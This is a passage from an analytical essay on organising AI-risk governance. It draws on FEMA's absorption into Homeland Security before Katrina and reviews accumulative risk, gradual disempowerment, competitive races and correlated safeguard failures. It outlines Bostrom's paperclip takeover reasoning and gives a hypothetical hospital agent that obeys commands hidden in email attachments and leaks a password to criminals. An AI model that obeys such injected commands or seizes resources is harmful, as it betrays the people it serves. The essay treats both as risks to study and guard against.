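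No known study has tested this on people who work on AI safety, and many of them are presumably motivated by more than bonuses. The theory allows for that, since workers in the model do some work even without a reward. Still, the model is a reason to look at how companies divide the work. OpenAI has separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement, but all three areas have capability thresholds, so this isn't the separation Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind. Anthropic comes closer by leaving societal impacts to a separate line of research, outside its scaling policy. This protects the slower work from launch deadlines, though a manager could still cut it.

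### The emergency agency that joined Homeland Security

The United States carried out a much larger merger of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had been independent since 1979 and handled all kinds of disasters. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, along with agencies responsible for borders, transport security and other work. Two and a half years later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, killed more than 1,300 people and drove more than 700,000 from their homes. The federal response was slow and disorganised.

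By then the department had a strong lean towards terrorism. Most of its planning scenarios were attacks, and programmes focused on terrorism got most of its grant money for police, fire and other emergency services, as GAO found shortly before the storm:

| Grants to emergency services | 2005 | Proposed for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes focused on terrorism | Almost $2.4 billion | About $2.6 billion |
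| Programmes for all hazards | About $960 million | About $720 million |
| Terrorism's share | 71% | 78% |

Funding for the two biggest terrorism programmes had grown about fifteenfold since 2001. Funding for the all-hazards programmes had also grown substantially, but more slowly, so until 2005 the share going to natural disasters fell even though the dollar amount did not. A cut to all-hazards grants was under consideration for 2006.

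Of the 39 local departments that answered GAO's question, 31 disagreed that federal training, exercises and grants were focused on all hazards. GAO didn't choose the departments at random, so the figure doesn't represent the whole country. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House of Representatives select committee, says that New Orleans asked to spend grant money on cheap, flat-bottomed aluminium boats for flood rescues, and officials refused. It also says that Alabama ran about 50 exercises a year, almost all of them involving terrorism, which state officials blamed on funding rules.

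The department's defenders argued that a radio bought for a terrorist attack also works in a hurricane. In 2004 the grants paid for more than $1 billion of equipment with both uses, including $925 million for communications. Responders can also practise an evacuation during an exercise about a chemical attack. This overlap limits how much the emphasis on terrorism can have weakened preparation for natural disasters, but it doesn't supply equipment needed specifically for floods, such as boats.

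FEMA's own readiness had fallen too. Its national response teams lost their training money after 2002, and in June 2004 its senior disaster coordinators warned the director that the teams were unprepared. When Katrina struck, the agency had about 500 vacancies in a workforce of about 2,500, and eight of its ten regional directors were serving in an acting capacity. FEMA had asked for $100 million in 2004 to plan for catastrophes and $100 million in 2005 for a disaster housing plan and better response teams. The Department of Homeland Security turned down both requests, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

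The Department of Homeland Security's own Office of Inspector General agreed with the main criticism, concluding in *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) that work on terrorism had "overshadowed that for natural hazards, both in perception and in application".

#### Explanations other than the merger

It would be easy to conclude that the merger caused the failure, and many emergency managers did. The record is messier than that.

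FEMA had failed in a similar way when it was independent. After Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, outside reviewers described it as "a patient in triage", with poor leadership and irregular funding. It improved a great deal under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager who became director in 1993. The agency was still independent, which suggests that leadership mattered a lot. Michael Brown, the director during Katrina, and most of his senior staff had little relevant experience before they joined the agency. The Senate chapter lists weak leadership, funding and staffing alongside the merger.

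The storm was also exceptional. The inspectors found that FEMA gave record support but that demand still overwhelmed it. Adjusting to a new national response plan slowed the agency further.

It is also unclear how much money FEMA lost because of the merger. Brown claimed that the agency lost $77.9 million between 2003 and 2005, and that its discretionary budget was 14.8 per cent smaller as a result. The department replied that most of this money had paid for shared services or had been transferred along with work that moved elsewhere, though the department's finance chief conceded that it took $25 million from FEMA's base budget.

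The hardest problem with this case is that the 2001 attacks led to both the merger and the money for terrorism. Congress set the purpose of the three largest terrorism programmes in law, and a presidential directive told the department to give terrorism special emphasis. Even if FEMA had stayed independent, the same billions would very likely have gone to terrorism programmes. The merger may have made things worse by putting the people who argued for work on floods and hurricanes under a secretary with other priorities, but one case isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the attacks.

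#### What the case says about the model

Grants that pay for one task and not another closely resemble the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and the local services responded as the model predicts, by holding terrorism exercises. Congress rewarded work on terrorism because terrorists had just killed thousands of people, not because the results were easier to measure. GAO noted that there were no basic, comparable standards for how well emergency services performed, so nobody could say what either kind of spending had achieved. A single terrible event can shift a merged organisation's priorities as much as any measurement can, and AI agencies may well face one.

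The department also tried separating the tasks, with poor results. According to the Heritage Foundation, the 2002 law moved most of FEMA into the department's emergency directorate but gave terrorism-related training to another office. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, then moved more of FEMA's preparedness grants to that office. This gave the terrorism specialists a clear job and, in principle, gave the hurricane specialists one too. But separating tasks only stops people from neglecting one for the other. It doesn't determine how much money each task gets, and most of the new money went to the terrorism side.

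The split was also badly placed, because it separated preparing for disasters from responding to them. The two are complements, the case in which *d* is negative, because people who have trained together work better together in a crisis. Brown had warned Ridge in 2003 that dividing them could make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated". He had an interest in keeping the programmes, but officials in the field made much the same point to the House committee, saying that colleagues shouldn't be meeting for the first time in an operations centre.

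Some people who wanted to fix FEMA therefore wanted to keep it in the department. At a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 109-974*), a supporter of rebuilding the agency proposed keeping it close to the Coast Guard and the law enforcement agencies, and putting preparedness and response "back together". Before the attacks, a national commission had similarly recommended building a homeland security agency around FEMA.

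For AI, this suggests deciding which teams to combine by how much they would learn from each other. The people who test models for cyber abilities and those who respond when an AI agent escapes its controls would learn a lot from each other, so they should probably work together. Someone studying a slow loss of trust would gain much less from joining them, and could easily end up working on the next emergency instead. That person needs a separate job, with funding that nobody can take away in a crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute now concentrates on security and no longer on bias. It could combine security work with work on slower harms only if the government gave the slower harms their own budget.

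## How gradual harms can lead to catastrophe

A harm spread thinly over 20 years could make a disaster more likely or harder to survive. If it did, anyone who set the slow harm aside to concentrate on the disaster would underestimate the disaster's likelihood or severity. Yet people who argue over whether diffuse harms or tail risks should come first usually assume that the two are separate.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

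Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to human extinction or a permanent collapse. The decisive route is the more familiar one. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people tell a superintelligent AI to make paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as it can. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal, including a trivial one.
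2. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and no danger of being switched off.
3. Modern infrastructure is so connected that such a system could extend its control quickly.
4. Each gain would make the system stronger, and nothing would hold it back.
5. A single misaligned system could therefore cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected the mistake.

The accumulative route starts with much more ordinary systems:

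1. Many AI systems do local damage, for example by spreading false information, exposing computer networks or putting people out of work.
2. The damage spreads through links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. The disruptions make one another worse.
4. Each disruption leaves society less able to recover from the next.
5. Eventually even a modest shock could set off failures from which society never recovers.

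Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have destroyed trust in public information. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

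The final attack in this scenario is sudden and malicious, but the slow harms determine whether the world recovers from it, so diffuse harm and tail risk are parts of the same disaster. The scenario illustrates the last step of the argument poorly, because that step calls for a modest shock and simultaneous blackouts on three continents are a large one. A better example would be an attack that a society could survive unless it had already been weakened.

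#### Recovery, feedback and evidence

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can become a global one, but also that societies can recover and that the same connections help them share vaccines and data.

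Another objection is that societies correct their mistakes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include feedback that reinforces a risk but omit feedback that would slow it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an example of reinforcing feedback in which a communications failure hinders emergency teams, delaying the repairs that would restore communications. But it also points out that responses can dampen a disruption, so analysts have to establish for each system whether feedback reinforces or dampens the disruption.

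Jedlička's complaint is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. Kasirzadeh also describes how resistance can backfire, when citizens oppose surveillance and governments respond with more of it. But her hypothesis depends on damaging feedback being stronger than corrective feedback, and she doesn't show that it would be.

The causal chain is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh answers that a complicated model is more realistic, and proposes computer simulations and monitoring for signs that society is close to a threshold. She leaves the question of where the thresholds lie to later work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues more convincingly that requiring a direct line from cause to failure rules out indirect causes from the start. The lack of a neat causal chain is therefore a bad reason to treat the risk as zero, though it's no reason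 to think the risk is high. The decisive route is also hard to test, since nobody has observed a superintelligent system taking over.

### Losing influence without any failure

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions' need for them may matter more.

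Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work. Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so most of them hand over more and more decisions to AI. As institutions need people less, people lose leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Losing leverage in one area then leads to losing it in others, for instance when companies use their AI profits to lobby for weaker rules. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

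In the milder version of this future, people are comfortable but have little say in anything important. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself. Someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort could accept their forecast of the milder version without calling it a catastrophe.

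#### Whether people would stop it

One objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm riots of the 1830s, and recent union campaigns against AI in creative industries. He adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The EU also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, let alone permanent.

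History supports this objection less than it seems to, because the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and AI could change that. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make surveillance and policing much more effective, so that a government could stop a protest before it grew. They respond to the point about differences between countries by arguing that a state that held back might lose power to states that didn't. This is plausible, but rich countries have kept expensive labour and environmental rules for decades despite competition.

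If Jedlička's criticism is right, a smooth decline is less likely. But resistance might not make a good outcome much more likely, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

Another hope is that one institution will make up for another's failures. A government could tax AI profits and support people who have lost their jobs. Chin expects that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to come downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem elsewhere. Citizens who live on state payments and pay little tax depend on the government's goodwill, while the government hardly depends on them. Support payments would still prevent much hardship, but they wouldn't restore people's bargaining power.

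Parts of the argument are testable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws become. If AI did far more of the work in some countries and their governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would be good evidence against the theory. But evidence for it might become clear only when the loss was already hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that loss.

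### Races and careless organisations

Gradual disempowerment is a long-term forecast, but slow pressures can also contribute to much more ordinary disasters. Kilian, who builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, describes three ways this can happen:

- Existing pressures affect how people build and use AI. A company might release an unsafe model because a competitor is about to release one.
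- AI changes the conditions in which people act. A model that helps to design weapons could give a small group abilities that only states used to have.
- The effects reinforce each other. By Kilian's account, US limits on selling advanced chips to China led to a black market and sped up China's own chipmaking, which intensified the rivalry behind the limits.

Kilian admits that deciding which came first is often a chicken-and-egg problem. To track these pressures, he proposes an index that covers how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces adopt it, how good AI policies are, and how dependent people become. Tracking the four trends would be useful, but adding them into one total, as Kilian suggests, would be riskier because a burst of new policies could hide a sharp rise in dependence.

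In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside list AI races and organisational risks alongside malicious use and rogue AIs. They consider failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. One of their examples is the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to develop in only 25 months as foreign competition grew. Its fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision.

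Organisational risks get a separate heading because disasters also happen without much competition. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax after poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people. When the *Challenger* shuttle exploded in 1986, the space race had largely faded, but NASA was still anxious to keep up its pace of launches, which shows that an organisation can create its own pressure. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same drift towards failure, however capable their systems become.

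The list includes only cases that ended badly and leaves out hurried projects that turned out fine. These cases are good evidence that pressure can contribute to a disaster, but we can't use them to estimate how much it raises the risk.

### One chain under several headings

In a hypothetical case, a company plans eight weeks of tests for an AI agent that handles a hospital's correspondence. After a rival announces a similar product, managers cut the tests to three weeks. Testers would have discovered in the sixth week that the agent obeys commands hidden in email attachments. Criminals discover this instead and send a hidden command that makes the agent give them a password. They lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. Operations are delayed and several patients die.

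| Step | Where a framework with separate categories would put it | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Managers cut the tests because of a rival | Structural harm, or nowhere if the framework has no such heading | A minimum testing period for every competitor |
| The flaw remains in the released product | Accidental harm | Outside testers, or a release to a few customers first |
| Criminals use the flaw | Malicious harm | Limits on what the agent can access, and monitoring for odd requests |
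| The hospital loses its records | Malicious harm, or emergency planning | Offline backups and staff who have practised working on paper |

An incident database would probably list all this as one cyberattack. Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk would exclude it, because they reserve the term for harms that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls. Better controls on this agent would have prevented the attack. Their definition helps a developer decide what it can fix by itself, but it can hide why many developers make the same mistake.

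How people classify an incident also affects what they do next. In a fictional story by Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI company's chief risk officer warns that its protections against hackers are too weak. Other executives answer that competitors do less. After a hacker comes close to breaking into a bank, the company blocks the kind of help he used and changes nothing else. Terrorists later use a more capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The executives had treated the first attack as a misuse problem they had solved, and never dealt with their own haste.

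#### Why safeguards fail together

Any one of the safeguards in the table could have saved the patients, so preventing this kind of attack does not require ending competition. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, following the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has holes but the holes seldom line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that this model treats failures as random, when they depend on how the whole system is built.

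Suppose a product has three safeguards, and each fails in 10 per cent of releases. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent of releases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that one release in ten is rushed, and that each safeguard fails in 55 per cent of rushed releases and 5 per cent of the others. Each safeguard still fails in 10 per cent of releases overall.

- Rushed releases: 0.1 × 0.55³ = 1.66%
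- Other releases: 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.01%

All three safeguards now fail together in about 1.7 per cent of releases, roughly 17 times as often as before. An inspector who checked each safeguard's average failure rate separately would see no difference.

### What a common cause is worth

The same problem arises when separate teams assess separate categories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious AI accident and the same chance of serious misuse. Competitive pressure doubles both to 2 per cent. The two events are otherwise independent and would do equal damage. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − accident risk) × (1 − misuse risk).

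| Action | Accident risk | Misuse risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2% | 2% | 3.96% |
| Halve the accident risk | 1% | 2% | 2.98% |
| Remove half of the extra risk from competition | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.98% |
| Remove all of the extra risk from competition | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |

Removing the competitive pressure would lower total risk twice as much as halving one risk, and removing only half the pressure would lower it by as much as halving one risk. But separate accident and misuse teams could easily turn this option down. Suppose better testing would halve the accident risk for £10 million, better security would halve the misuse risk for £10 million, and an agreement to ease competition would do both for £15 million. The accident team would choose testing because it lowers accident risk by the same one percentage point as the agreement for less money, and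 the misuse team would choose security for the same reason. Together they would spend £20 million on a result the agreement could have achieved for £15 million.

The comparison depends on some generous assumptions. An agreement might collapse. If it cost the same as halving one risk, it would need about a 50 per cent chance of working to be equally good. Better testing could also be worth more than the table suggests, because attackers exploit accidental flaws, as they did at the hospital. If half of the misuse risk came from such flaws, halving the number of flaws would lower the chance of a disaster to about 2.5 per cent. Nobody has measured whether competition doubles these risks or raises them by a tenth. The example does show that a team looking at one category will undervalue any measure that also helps another.

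### Analysing together, deciding separately

Kasirzadeh wants people to analyse social harms and catastrophes together, but she recommends different institutions for different kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she proposes central control with international monitoring of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

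It doesn't require a single score either, and adding up scores could overstate the risk by counting the same disasters twice. In the example, accidents and misuse together account for about four percentage points of risk, and competition causes about two of those. If officials list competition as a third risk, their scores add up to six. It would be more accurate to record competition as a cause of accidents and misuse, and to note how much each would fall without it.

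The teams also do not need a common budget. If each contributed £7.5 million to the agreement, both would get the reduction they wanted for less than the £10 million each had planned to spend. Someone would need to notice the shared cause and arrange the deal, but could do so with a fairly small fund.

Safeguards should still differ, because removing a common cause leaves some of each risk behind. The Sverdlovsk laboratory, for example, had no commercial rivals but still leaked anthrax. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about the race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities: AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, including accumulative ones, so a country that aligned its AI with human intentions would still face misuse and slower dangers. "Independent" here means that solving one problem leaves the others unsolved. The risks can still share a cause,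 and the race is an obvious candidate.

Connecting slow harms to catastrophes too freely is risky, because advocates can describe a collapse for almost any harm, just as they can describe an ever deadlier worst case. Kasirzadeh herself accepts that many social harms don't lead to collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a useful test, which is whether a disruption weakens people's ability to monitor events, communicate, make decisions or intervene. Distrust of health advice clearly could, since fewer people would follow instructions in a pandemic, and researchers can measure that effect in smaller outbreaks. It's much harder to see how an image search that shows mostly male chief executives would. Its harm should be judged by how it affects the people it misrepresents.
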